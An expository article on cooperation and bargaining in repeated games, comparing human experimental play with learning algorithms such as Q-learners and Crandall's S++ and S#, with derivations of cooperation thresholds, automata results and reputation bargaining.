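# Cooperation in Repeated Bargaining: Learning Agents Compared with Humans

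## Repeated games, bargaining and how people play them

In a repeated game, the same players play a game many times and can react to what happened in earlier rounds. Economists use these games to study parties that will meet again and whose interests partly conflict, such as two firms setting prices in the same market or a union and an employer. The parties may cooperate, one may exploit the other, or they may never reach an agreement.

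For decades, experiments on these games mostly used human players. Researchers now also test learning agents, which are programs that get their strategy from experience or training, and compare them with people. The results have been mixed. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, found that one learning algorithm earned more playing a copy of itself than people earned playing each other. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that another kind of learning program mostly cooperated less than people did. Interpreting either result requires knowing the games and how people usually play them.

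### The prisoner's dilemma

In a social dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. In the standard case, the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports an experiment in which students at New York University played this game. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. Two defectors got 25 each, and two cooperators each got R points, where R was 32, 40 or 48 depending on the session.

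Defection earns more points whatever the other player does, since 50 is more than R and 25 is more than 12. Two players who meet once and care only about their own points will therefore both defect and get 25, although each would get R if both cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other would not be better than cooperating, because 50 and 12 average 31, which is less than R.

Repetition gives each player something to lose. Suppose that after every round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. A player who cares about expected points then weighs the next round's payoff by δ, the one after by δ², and so on, which is why economists also call δ a discount factor. Suppose further that the other player cooperates until someone defects, and from then on defects for good. Cooperating throughout earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in all. Defecting now earns 50 once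 and 25 in each later round, worth 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ 50 − 25δ, and hence

δ ≥ (50 − R)/25.

The threshold is 0.72 for R = 32, 0.40 for R = 40 and 0.08 for R = 48. No threat other than permanent defection can lower it, because permanent defection already limits a player to 25, which the player can always secure by defecting.

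The argument holds only if the players don't know which round will be the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the second-last round either, because doing so can't affect what happens in the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters avoid this by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the game continues.

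The idea is nearly as old as the game. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, recounts how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND corporation had two people play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in 1950. The pair both cooperated in 60 rounds and both defected in only 14, and Flood took this as evidence against game theory. The mathematician John Nash replied that the 100 rounds formed one large game. He pointed out that a strategy of cooperating until the other defects, and defecting ever after, would be an equilibrium if the stopping point were uncertain. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone.)

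### Many equilibria, and a bargaining problem

Above the threshold, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection in every round, because the best response to someone who always defects is to defect. Many other patterns are equilibria too, including lopsided ones in which one player occasionally defects and the other tolerates it because the alternative is worse. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. In the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986, two sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them.

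Even patient players must settle which equilibrium to play, and they may rank the equilibria differently. This is a bargaining problem because several agreements are better than none, but the parties disagree about which is best. Following the economist Ken Binmore, Skyrms makes the strong claim that the folk theorems turn a repeated game into a bargaining game with infinitely many efficient equilibria.

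Chicken shows the conflict more plainly than the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used, each player either holds back or claims the larger share. If both hold back, each gets 0.84. If only one claims, the claimant gets 1.00 and the other gets 0.33. If both claim, both get nothing. A single round has two equilibria in which the players choose fixed actions. In each, one player claims and the other holds back, and each player prefers the equilibrium in which they are the claimant.

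The Nash bargaining solution picks from such a set the agreement that maximises the product of the players' gains over what each gets without agreement. Finding it therefore requires a no-agreement value for each player. A common choice is the security value, the most that a player can guarantee whatever the other does. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (2012) uses the pair of security values as its disagreement point. In Chicken, a player who always shows restraint gets at least 0.33, and an opponent who always claims can hold the player to that figure, so the no-agreement value is 0.33 for both.

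| Outcome in Chicken | Average payoffs | Gains over 0.33 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.51 and 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Players take turns claiming | 0.665 and 0.665 | 0.335 and 0.335 | 0.11 |
| One always claims, the other always gives way | 1.00 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0 | 0 |

Mutual restraint is the Nash bargaining solution. Taking turns is just as equal, but the pair earns less than it could. The bully's outcome has a Nash product of zero because the player who gives way does no better than with no agreement.

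Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium of a single round, since either player could claim and get 1.00 instead of 0.84. In the repeated game, the threat of punishment can sustain it. If a player who breaks the agreement must give way in every later round, that player gets 1.00 once and 0.33 in each round thereafter, so restraint is at least as good when δ is 0.16/0.67 (about 0.24) or more. This requirement is modest, but reaching the agreement is harder, because a player who believes the other will back down has an incentive to keep claiming.

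The same calculation gives mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma above. With R = 32 and a no-agreement value of 25, cooperating gives a product of 7 × 7 = 49, compared with 6 × 6 = 36 for taking turns.

### Four strategies

A strategy for a repeated game is a rule for what to do after every possible history of play. Much of the discussion of the prisoner's dilemma is about four simple strategies.

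Always defect ignores the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. It is the harshest trigger strategy, and the threshold for δ is derived from its threat of permanent defection. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates in the first round and then whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round, even if both defected.

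The last three strategies lead to the same play as long as nobody defects, but they respond differently to a defection. Suppose two players have been cooperating and one defects once by mistake. If both follow grim trigger, cooperation ends for good. If both follow tit-for-tat, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. If both follow win-stay, lose-shift, both defect in the next round, which leads both to cooperate again in the round after.

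Because win-stay, lose-shift forgives after a single round of punishment, a deliberate defector gains 50 − R now and loses only R − 25 in the following round. The punishment deters defection only if δ ≥ (50 − R)/(R − 25). This threshold is 0.67 for R = 40, and for R = 32 no continuation probability is high enough. The strategy also does badly against always defect, because it goes back to cooperating every second round and earns 12 in each of those rounds.

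### How people play

Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students play between 23 and 77 repeated games each, with a new random partner for every game. R and the continuation probability stayed fixed within each session. The table shows the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all the games.

| R | Threshold for δ | Cooperation at δ = 0.50 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
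| 32 | 0.72 | 9.8% | 25.6% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39.0% | 85.1% |

Cooperation rises with both δ and R, but it does not jump to a high level once δ passes the threshold. With R = 40 and δ = 0.50, cooperation is comfortably an equilibrium, yet fewer than one student in five began by cooperating.

A likely reason is doubt about whether the partner will cooperate. The threshold assumes that the other player is certain to cooperate at first, so it ignores the 12 points that a cooperator gets from a defector. If the partner is instead equally likely to follow grim trigger or always defect, cooperating is the better choice only if δ ≥ (63 − R)/38, which comes to 0.82, 0.61 and 0.39 for the three values of R. Economists call cooperation risk dominant above this second threshold. It separates cooperative sessions from uncooperative ones better than the first threshold does,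 but still imperfectly. With R = 48 and δ = 0.50, cooperation is risk dominant, but most students opened by defecting.

Experience greatly changes how much people cooperate. In the only combination where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, R = 32 with δ = 0.50, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in games that began in the first ten rounds of a session to 5.5% in games that began after 110 rounds. In the sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, first-round cooperation rose from 47% to 71% over the same span. Beginners hardly respond to δ, so an experiment that lets people play only one repeated game can be a poor guide to how they play once they understand it.

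These patterns hold beyond one laboratory. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018) pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. By the seventh repeated game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. The evidence suggests that people cooperate mainly for strategic reasons, to keep their partner cooperating.

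Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, extended that collection to 161 sessions and 2,612 participants, excluding one-shot games. People cooperated in 44.1% of all choices. The rate was 10.5% where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 18.6% where it could be one but was not risk dominant, and 53.6% where it was both. Kasberger and colleagues have since added human sessions with high values of both R and δ, a range where earlier experiments had little data.

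People's choices were mostly steady from round to round, even though the average cooperation rate was 44%. After both players had cooperated, people cooperated again 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.2% after both had defected. When only one had cooperated, each player cooperated in the next round roughly a third of the time. Most of the difference between treatments comes from the first round, and Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted cooperation rates well with a model in which experience changes only how people play the first round of a new game.

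People are therefore highly but not perfectly loyal, where loyalty means not deviating from mutual cooperation once it has begun. If every player deviated independently at the average rate of 3.4% per round, a cooperating pair would have about a 7% chance of breaking down in any given round and an even chance of lasting ten rounds. Deviations probably cluster in some people and some sessions, so many pairs will last much longer and others will break down early. An agent that never deviates is clearly more loyal than the average person, and the difference grows with the length of the game.

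Studies are fairly consistent about which strategies people follow. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey reports estimates for 17 treatments, and in 15 of them always defect, tit-for-tat and grim trigger together made up the majority. Win-stay, lose-shift was never common. These figures are mostly inferred from players' choices, and when both players cooperate to the end, their choices don't show what either would have done after a defection. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) avoided this problem by having participants state their strategies, and the same three were the most common.

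In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Romero and Rosokha (2023) let participants set a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Most participants built some randomness into their strategies, but about 30% constructed one of the three simple strategies exactly, out of more than ten billion possibilities, and another 25% came close. Strategies became less random with experience.

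### What a "learned strategy" can mean

People in these experiments learn between games, mainly whether cooperation is worth trying. For programs, "learned" can refer to at least three different arrangements.

A program can learn during play which of several ready-made strategies to follow. S++, the algorithm that did well in the experiment of Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, does this. It starts with a set of "experts", each of which plays a particular equilibrium strategy, and chooses which one to follow based on its results against the current partner. It can settle on an expert within a few dozen rounds and can drop it if the results are poor.

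Other programs learn their strategy from scratch in a long training phase, usually by Q-learning. The program estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation and updates these estimates from the payoffs. After training, researchers often stop the updates and test the resulting strategy, called a frozen policy. A frozen policy can still react to the other player. For example, a policy that remembers one round has an entry for each of the four possible outcomes of that round, and one of those entries may well be to punish the other player. But the policy can no longer revise its entries, even if they lead to low payoffs.

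A language model's strategy comes from its weights, the numbers set by training on text and later fine-tuning. The researcher describes the game in words, and the model chooses its moves. It may never have trained on that particular game. Its weights normally stay fixed during play, so it can use earlier rounds only through the record of play in its input.

Fifty rounds of unbroken cooperation therefore mean something different for S++ than for a frozen policy. S++ could have switched to another expert at any point, whereas a frozen policy had to keep cooperating as long as its entry for mutual cooperation specified cooperating again. Whether the frozen policy's behavior counts as commitment depends on what the agent could have done instead.

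## Commitment, incentive and inability to defect

A person who cooperates for 50 rounds may be protecting future payoffs, keeping a promise, or failing to notice that defection would pay. A program may also cooperate for different reasons. The record of play can look the same whatever the reason, but the reason matters once the partner, the payoffs or the length of the game changes.

### Three explanations

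One explanation is that the agent has an incentive to cooperate, because deviating would not increase its expected payoff. An agent that cooperates for this reason will stop if the continuation probability drops below the threshold for cooperation, or if it learns that the partner never punishes deviation.

Another explanation is commitment. The agent could have deviated, and may later want to, but it has removed the option or attached a penalty to it. Commitments often work through incentives. For example, a firm that signs a contract with a penalty clause then has an incentive to comply. This differs from other incentives because the firm deliberately created it for itself before it was tempted to deviate.

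The remaining explanation is inability to defect. An agent may lack the option, as when a program chooses among ready-made experts and none of them defects. It may have the option but never have learned its value, like a Q-learner that has rarely tried defecting and still has a low estimate of what it yields. Or it may have all the information it needs to work out that defecting would benefit it, but never do the computation.

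*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models a player who skips some of the work of checking a trusted partner's moves. The player starts with tit-for-tat. Once the partner has cooperated often enough, the player cooperates unconditionally and checks the partner's move with only probability p in each round. If a check reveals a defection, the player returns to tit-for-tat. This strategy can outcompete ordinary tit-for-tat when checking noticeably reduces the player's payoff, but a partner can exploit it by cooperating until trusted and then defecting. With p = 0.1, such a partner defects about ten times on average in a long game before being caught.

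This example also shows how the explanations can overlap. In any given round, the trusting player cooperates without considering the alternative. That habit may still be a good response to incentives if checking every round would leave the player worse off than the occasional betrayal would.

### Schelling on binding oneself

Binding oneself can be an advantage because it changes what the other side does. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Any higher price would cost the buyer more than $21,000 in all, so the buyer would rather walk away. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept it.

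The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer can't undo it. A seller who doesn't know about it will hold out for more, and the buyer will lose the house. A seller who can reach the third party may pay them a modest sum to cancel the bet. If the buyer and seller negotiate by letter and each signs a binding offer before receiving the other's, they may commit to incompatible prices and lose the sale.

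An incapacity can have the same effect even if nobody chose it. In Schelling's example, a driver is going too fast to stop, so another driver who realises this has to give way. Schelling borrows the legal term "last clear chance" for this principle. The driver who can still avoid the accident has the last chance to do so, and therefore must take it.

In Chicken, whether a player benefits from being unable to hold back can depend on whether the other player knows about it. If the other player knows, they would get 0.33 for holding back and nothing for claiming, so they hold back and the first player gets 1.00. If the other player doesn't know and expects to win the contest, both claim and get nothing.

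In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a visible inability to defect can be a serious weakness. A partner who knows that the other player will always cooperate can take 50 points every round and leave that player with 12. A useful commitment has to be conditional, so that the player cannot defect first but can still retaliate. Schelling analyses a related game in which one side must combine a promise with a threat, because neither is enough alone.

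Schelling treats a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain. The parties need one whenever an agreement leaves either of them an incentive to cheat. If no court will enforce the agreement, the prospect of future dealings may, provided it is worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. The threshold for δ is based on the same comparison. If the parties have no future dealings, Schelling suggests creating some by dividing the exchange into steps. For example, two donors who each agree to give a million dollars if the other does can pay in small instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment at a time.

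With a frozen policy, it is usually the developer who binds the program, by stopping its updates. The closest case in Schelling's essay is a negotiator sent out with instructions that nobody can change in time. A developer who freezes a policy and lets the other side inspect it may gain the advantage of a commitment. If the other side doesn't know that the policy is frozen, it can infer how firm the policy is only from play.

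### Players who can't keep count

In theory, cooperation unravels when both players know which round is the last. In experiments, players often cooperate anyway, as Flood and Dresher found in 1950. One line of theory explains this by assuming limits on what the players can compute.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes a simple case in which the players are automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state prescribes a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. If the game lasts N rounds and each player has at least two states but fewer than N, cooperation can be an equilibrium.

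To see why, suppose the game has 50 rounds, R = 40, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for 49 rounds and defect in the last, when the partner can no longer respond. Defecting earlier gains 10 points but loses at least 15 in the next round. As long as the partner cooperates, each state of an automaton always leads to the same next state. An automaton that cooperates 49 times and then defects must therefore pass through 50 different states, since a repeated state would start a loop of endless cooperation. With 49 states or fewer, an automaton cannot make this deviation, so two players using tit-for-tat are in equilibrium.

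The general result goes back to Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), and it does not require such small automata. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman states that for any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives the players an average payoff within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. These automata can have many more states than there are rounds. In the equilibria, the players have to remember a series of random moves, which uses up states they could otherwise use to count rounds.

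But if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds at a fast enough rate, the equilibria are the same as for players with no limit on states, and both players defect in every round.

Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, consider Neyman's strategies too complicated to explain why people cooperate. They reduce players' payoffs for using memory instead of limiting how much they can use. In their game, each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and −3 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets −5. Payoffs in round m are multiplied by δ^m. Each player receives the partner's previous move as an input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory of its own.

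The best response to tit-for-tat is again to defect only in the last round, which gains 2 points, worth 2δ^N at the start of the game. But this requires the player to track the round number, and using memory lowers the player's payoff by at least α. If α ≥ 2δ^N, the gain is no larger than this reduction. A player without memory could defect at random, but would be at least as likely to defect too early as in the last round, and each early defection gains 2 points and then loses 6. Tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium if δ is between 0.5 and 1 and the game has more than two rounds.

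The required penalty on memory shrinks quickly as games get longer. With δ = 0.9, it is 0.70 for ten rounds and 0.01 for 50. It must apply to both players, because a player without it cooperates until the last round and then defects.

The two theories predict the same cooperation for different reasons. Neyman's player cannot count the rounds in order to defect at the end, whereas Halpern and Pass's player can, but the gain is not worth the memory it takes. Raising the reward for a final defection could distinguish the theories, because only Halpern and Pass's player would start counting. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a large enough penalty for switching strategies can "explain" almost any strategy, but reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be imperfect because changing is a bother. The explanation is more convincing when there is independent evidence of the penalty.

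Costs of this kind can also destroy cooperation. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) studies an infinitely repeated game in which players pay for every state in their automaton, whether or not they use it. When both players use grim trigger, neither reaches the punishment state, so either could avoid paying for it by dropping it and always cooperating. The other player could then defect without being punished.

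Cooperation can survive if the players use their punishment states at the start. Muhammad and Joseph describe automata that both defect for a set number of rounds, as a kind of password, and then cooperate. If one player departs from this sequence, the other's automaton returns to the beginning. With the payoffs above and R = 40, cooperation survives the largest deduction per state when the password lasts two rounds. A player who always defects then repeatedly gets 25 twice and 50 once, an average of 33.3 instead of 40, but uses two fewer states. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium as long as each state reduces a player's payoff by no more than 3.33 points per round. This fails if players can replace their automata during the game, because each would discard the password states once the opening was over.

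### Obstinacy and delay

Persistence is not always cooperative. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) models two bargainers dividing a pie, either of whom may be obstinate. An obstinate bargainer insists on a fixed share and never accepts less. A flexible bargainer would accept less but can imitate an obstinate one in the hope that the other side gives in. If their demands together exceed the pie, they wait until one concedes.

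Suppose both demand 0.6 and discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. Conceding now yields 0.4. Waiting a short time costs 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per unit of time, and it brings a chance of getting 0.6 instead, which is 0.2 more. A flexible bargainer is indifferent between conceding and waiting if the other side concedes at a rate λ for which 0.2λ = 0.04, so

λ = 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2.

In equilibrium, each side concedes at this rate. If one side conceded faster, the other would do better to wait, and if it conceded more slowly, the other would concede at once. For unequal bargainers, side i concedes at the rate λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − aᵢ)/(aᵢ + aⱼ − 1), where a is a side's demand and r is its discount rate. A side's concession rate thus depends on how impatient its opponent is.

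Delay lowers the payoffs of flexible bargainers. Each is indifferent between waiting and conceding, so each can expect only 0.4, whereas an immediate equal split would give both 0.5. The longer neither side concedes, the more convinced each becomes that the other is obstinate. If each is obstinate with probability z, all flexible bargainers have conceded by time −ln(z)/λ, or about 15 units of time for z = 0.05. The chance that both are obstinate and never agree is z², which is 1 in 400 for the same z.

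Demanding more does not necessarily make a bargainer stronger. If one side demands 0.5 and the other 0.6, with the same discount rates and z = 0.01, the formula in Levin (2006), in notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives a probability of about 60% that the greedier side concedes at the start. The greedier side can get 0.5 by conceding, while the other side can get only 0.4, so the greedier side loses more from each unit of delay.

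Abreu and Gul show that delay disappears as obstinacy becomes very rare, if the bargainers can choose among a wide range of demands to imitate. Their shares are then inversely proportional to their discount rates, so equally patient bargainers get half each. But if 0.6 is the only obstinate demand and the two sides are alike, the concession rate stays at 0.2 however small z is, so delay persists.

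Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that participants imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced. A frozen policy that always demands the larger share isn't imitating an obstinate type. It can't concede, so two such policies with incompatible demands will never agree.

### Four tests

Researchers can't directly observe why an agent cooperates, but they can change the situation and see how the agent responds. The table gives the result each explanation predicts.

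| Test | Incentive | Commitment | Inability to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make cooperation less rewarding | Cooperation falls | Cooperation continues while the commitment binds | Cooperation continues |
| Force one player to deviate | The partner punishes enough to make deviation unprofitable | Punishment is unnecessary | Punishment is unnecessary |
| Pair the agent with a partner who never punishes | The agent defects once it discovers this | The agent keeps cooperating | The agent keeps cooperating |
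| Let the agent resume learning against a fixed partner | It finds no profitable deviation | It may find one but remains bound | It may find one if it had merely never learned its value |

In most of these tests, an agent that has committed to cooperating looks the same as one that is unable to defect. Telling them apart requires knowing how the agent came to be bound and whether it had another option at the time.

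People respond clearly to worse incentives. The students in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment cooperated less when either R or δ was lower. For programs, much of the evidence comes from simulated markets, where keeping prices high corresponds to cooperating and undercutting a rival to defecting. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) report in *Algorithmic Collusion* that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion cannot be an equilibrium. They call this "spurious" collusion, and incentives in the repeated game can't explain it.

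A frozen policy won't react to new payoffs that it doesn't observe, so for this test researchers have to train new policies under the changed incentives. If the new policies cooperate less, the payoffs affected what the programs learned, but the resulting strategies may still not form an equilibrium.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that Q-learning algorithms punished a forced price cut for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) also found punishment, and the most successful algorithms had learned a win-stay, lose-shift strategy.

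A hostile response isn't necessarily a deterrent, however. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) reports that price wars followed price increases as well as price cuts. A useful control is therefore to force a deviation that doesn't hurt the partner. To deter a deviation, the punishment must also lower the deviator's payoff by more than the deviation raises it. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, visibly punishes a defection, but too mildly to deter one when R = 40 and δ = 0.50.

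An agent that exploits a partner who cooperates unconditionally can clearly defect, and its cooperation with other partners probably depends on their responses. Continued cooperation is harder to interpret, because tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay/lose-shift never defect first and so would also cooperate with such a partner indefinitely.

Forcing the agent to defect once makes the test more informative. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation in the next round because the partner has just cooperated. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting because the two players' choices still differ. So an agent that had never encountered the profitable option may begin to exploit it after one forced defection.

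Courthoud, in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, fixed the strategies of an algorithm's competitors and let that algorithm continue to learn. The retrained algorithm found a way to exploit its opponent when the algorithms had been colluding, but found no better strategy when they had been competing. The colluding algorithm's original policy was therefore not a best response to its opponent, so incentives alone do not explain the cooperation. The deviation might not stay profitable if the opponent were also learning, because the opponent could respond.

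If renewed learning finds no better policy, the original policy may be a best response, or the search may have been too weak. When the partner is simple, a researcher can calculate whether the policy is a best response. Muhammad and Joseph use an earlier result by Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein that, against a fixed automaton, some automaton with no more states than the fixed one achieves the highest possible long-run average payoff. A researcher who knows the partner's states can therefore compute the best response and compare it with the agent's behavior.

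## S#, an algorithm that learns to cooperate with people

Between 2014 and 2018, the computer scientist Jacob Crandall and several co-authors carried out the first large comparison of people with learning agents that adapt fast enough to play them. The main obstacle had been that most learning algorithms needed far more than the 100 or so rounds that researchers can reasonably ask a person to play. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues simulated eight algorithms playing copies of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. For well over 100 rounds, five earned about what random play would earn. Two quickly settled into mutual defection, and only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. S# is a later version of S++ that also exchanges messages with its partner.

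### How S++ chooses a strategy

Before the first round, S++ uses the payoff table to compute its experts, the ready-made strategies it chooses among. To do so, it looks for agreements the two players might reach. It picks a weight ω between 0 and 1 and finds the joint actions that maximise ω times its own payoff plus (1 − ω) times the partner's. It repeats this for several weights, then adds agreements in which the players alternate between two of the results. It ignores longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to follow.

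In the prisoner's dilemma that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used, two cooperators get 0.60 each and two defectors get 0.20 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1.00 and the cooperator gets nothing.

| Agreement | S++ gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| S++ always defects, partner always cooperates | 1.00 | 0 |
| S++ defects every second round, partner always cooperates | 0.80 | 0.30 |
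| Both always cooperate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The players take turns defecting | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partner defects every second round, S++ always cooperates | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Partner always defects, S++ always cooperates | 0 | 1.00 |

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) tested a version of S# with people in *Cooperating with machines*. This version keeps five agreements. One is the most equal, two give one player as much as possible while leaving the other at least their security value, and two add variety. Each agreement yields two experts. One plays its part of the agreement, and the other is a trigger strategy that also punishes the partner for departing from it. The remaining three of the 13 experts include a strategy that guarantees the security value and a reinforcement learner that estimates how the partner reacts to the previous round and computes a best response.

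The trigger strategies punish a partner's defection until it has become unprofitable. Suppose both players are cooperating and the partner defects once, getting 1.00 instead of 0.60. S++ then defects, which holds the partner to at most 0.20 per round. After one round of punishment, the partner has 1.20 in total, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. After a second round, the partner has 1.40 instead of 1.80, so S++ stops punishing and offers cooperation again.

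S++ chooses among its experts by repeating five steps:

1. It calculates each expert's potential, the average payoff that the expert could reasonably earn. For a trigger strategy, this is the payoff if the partner responds in the partner's own best interest.
2. It sets aside every expert whose potential is below the aspiration level α, a running estimate of the payoff S++ can achieve.
3. It selects one of the remaining experts. If the current expert's recent payoff has reached α, S++ keeps it. Otherwise it may switch to a random expert from the remaining set, and the further the payoff fell short, the more likely it is to switch.
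4. It follows the selected expert for m rounds.
5. It updates the aspiration level using its average payoff R over those rounds: α ← λ^m α + (1 − λ^m)R, where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Economists call step 3 a satisficing rule because its goal is a payoff that is good enough. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) describes the original version, in which the aspiration level starts at the highest potential of any expert. In this prisoner's dilemma, that is 0.80, from the trigger strategy in which the player insists on defecting every second round. A partner who gives in gets 0.30, which is still better than the 0.20 from mutual defection.

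Suppose the partner refuses and both players defect, so that S++ earns 0.20 per round. If λ^m = 0.9, the first update gives

α = 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74.

The next three updates bring α to 0.686, 0.637 and 0.594. The trigger strategy that offers mutual cooperation has a potential of 0.60, so S++ can't select it until the fourth update. S++ still can't select taking turns defecting, which has a potential of 0.50.

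How long α takes to fall depends on λ. Crandall set λ to 0.99, and 0.99^10 is about 0.9, so the four updates correspond to roughly 40 rounds. Crandall's version updates α every few rounds, but the updates compound, so α takes about as long to fall. S++ can therefore spend much of a 50-round game making demands that its partner rejects. Even after α has fallen far enough, S++ may try a demanding expert again before it selects the fair one, because the demanding experts remain available.

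Once both players cooperate, S++ earns 0.60 per round. Its aspiration level then rises towards 0.60 but never exceeds it, so step 3 always keeps the current expert, without needing to calculate whether defection would earn more. By itself, this rule would make S++ resemble an agent that cooperates because it never considers defecting.

S++ sometimes defects for profit. Crandall added an override that makes it follow the reinforcement learner whenever that expert's potential reaches the aspiration level and its past payoffs are at least as good as those of any other available expert. Against a partner who always cooperates, the reinforcement learner soon learns to defect in every round. A second override switches S++ to the safe strategy if its total payoff falls more than 100 points below what it would have earned by getting the security value every round. This can't happen in a 50-round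 game with payoffs between 0 and 1.

### S++ against other algorithms

Crandall designed S++ partly in response to a problem with "no-regret" learning, a popular approach to games. An algorithm's regret is how much more its best expert would have earned against the partner's actual moves than the algorithm did. This calculation treats the partner's moves as fixed, but in a repeated game they depend on what the algorithm does.

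For example, over 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma above, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 0.60 per round, while always defecting earns an average of 0.24 (1.00 in the first round and 0.20 in each of the other 19). But a player who always defects has no regret, while one who always cooperates has high regret, because tit-for-tat cooperated throughout and defecting against those same moves would have earned 1.00 per round. Crandall instead measures "disappointment", which compares the algorithm's payoff with what its best expert would have earned if the partner had reacted to that expert. By this measure, always cooperating is the better choice.

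Crandall and colleagues then compared S++ with 24 other algorithms. They used the 144 types of game that arise when two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. Games lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. They ranked the algorithms on six measures, including average payoff, worst-case performance and success in elimination tournaments. The table shows some of the results, with 1 as the best rank.

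| Algorithm | Payoff rank, 100 rounds | Payoff rank, 1,000 rounds | Payoff rank, 50,000 rounds | Mean rank on all measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | 6 | 6 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 14.4 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3 (a no-regret learner) | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | 17 | 24 | 17.6 |
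| Random play | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24.4 |

S++ never ranked below second on any measure at any game length. Q-learning did much better in the longest games, which are far too long for people to play. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift did worse as games got longer, because they follow fixed rules and can't adapt to their partner.

Bully insists on the agreement that is best for itself among those its partner has reason to accept. This works well against partners that learn to give way, and Bully tied for the highest average payoff in the longest games. But it ranked 20th for worst-case performance in those games. In Chicken, for instance, two copies of Bully would both keep claiming the larger share and get nothing.

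The comparison also helps separate the quality of the experts from the way S++ chooses among them. With a simpler set of experts, the mean rank of S++ worsened from 1.2 to 6.1. That was still better than EEE, which had the full set but a mean rank of 9.1. EEE mostly followed whichever expert had earned the most so far and occasionally tried another at random. Exp3 did even worse. Algorithm S, which uses the satisficing rule without first removing experts based on their potential, had a mean rank of 6.4. Crandall's explanation is that an algorithm that samples many experts early on keeps changing its behavior, so partners can't make sense of it and coordination fails.

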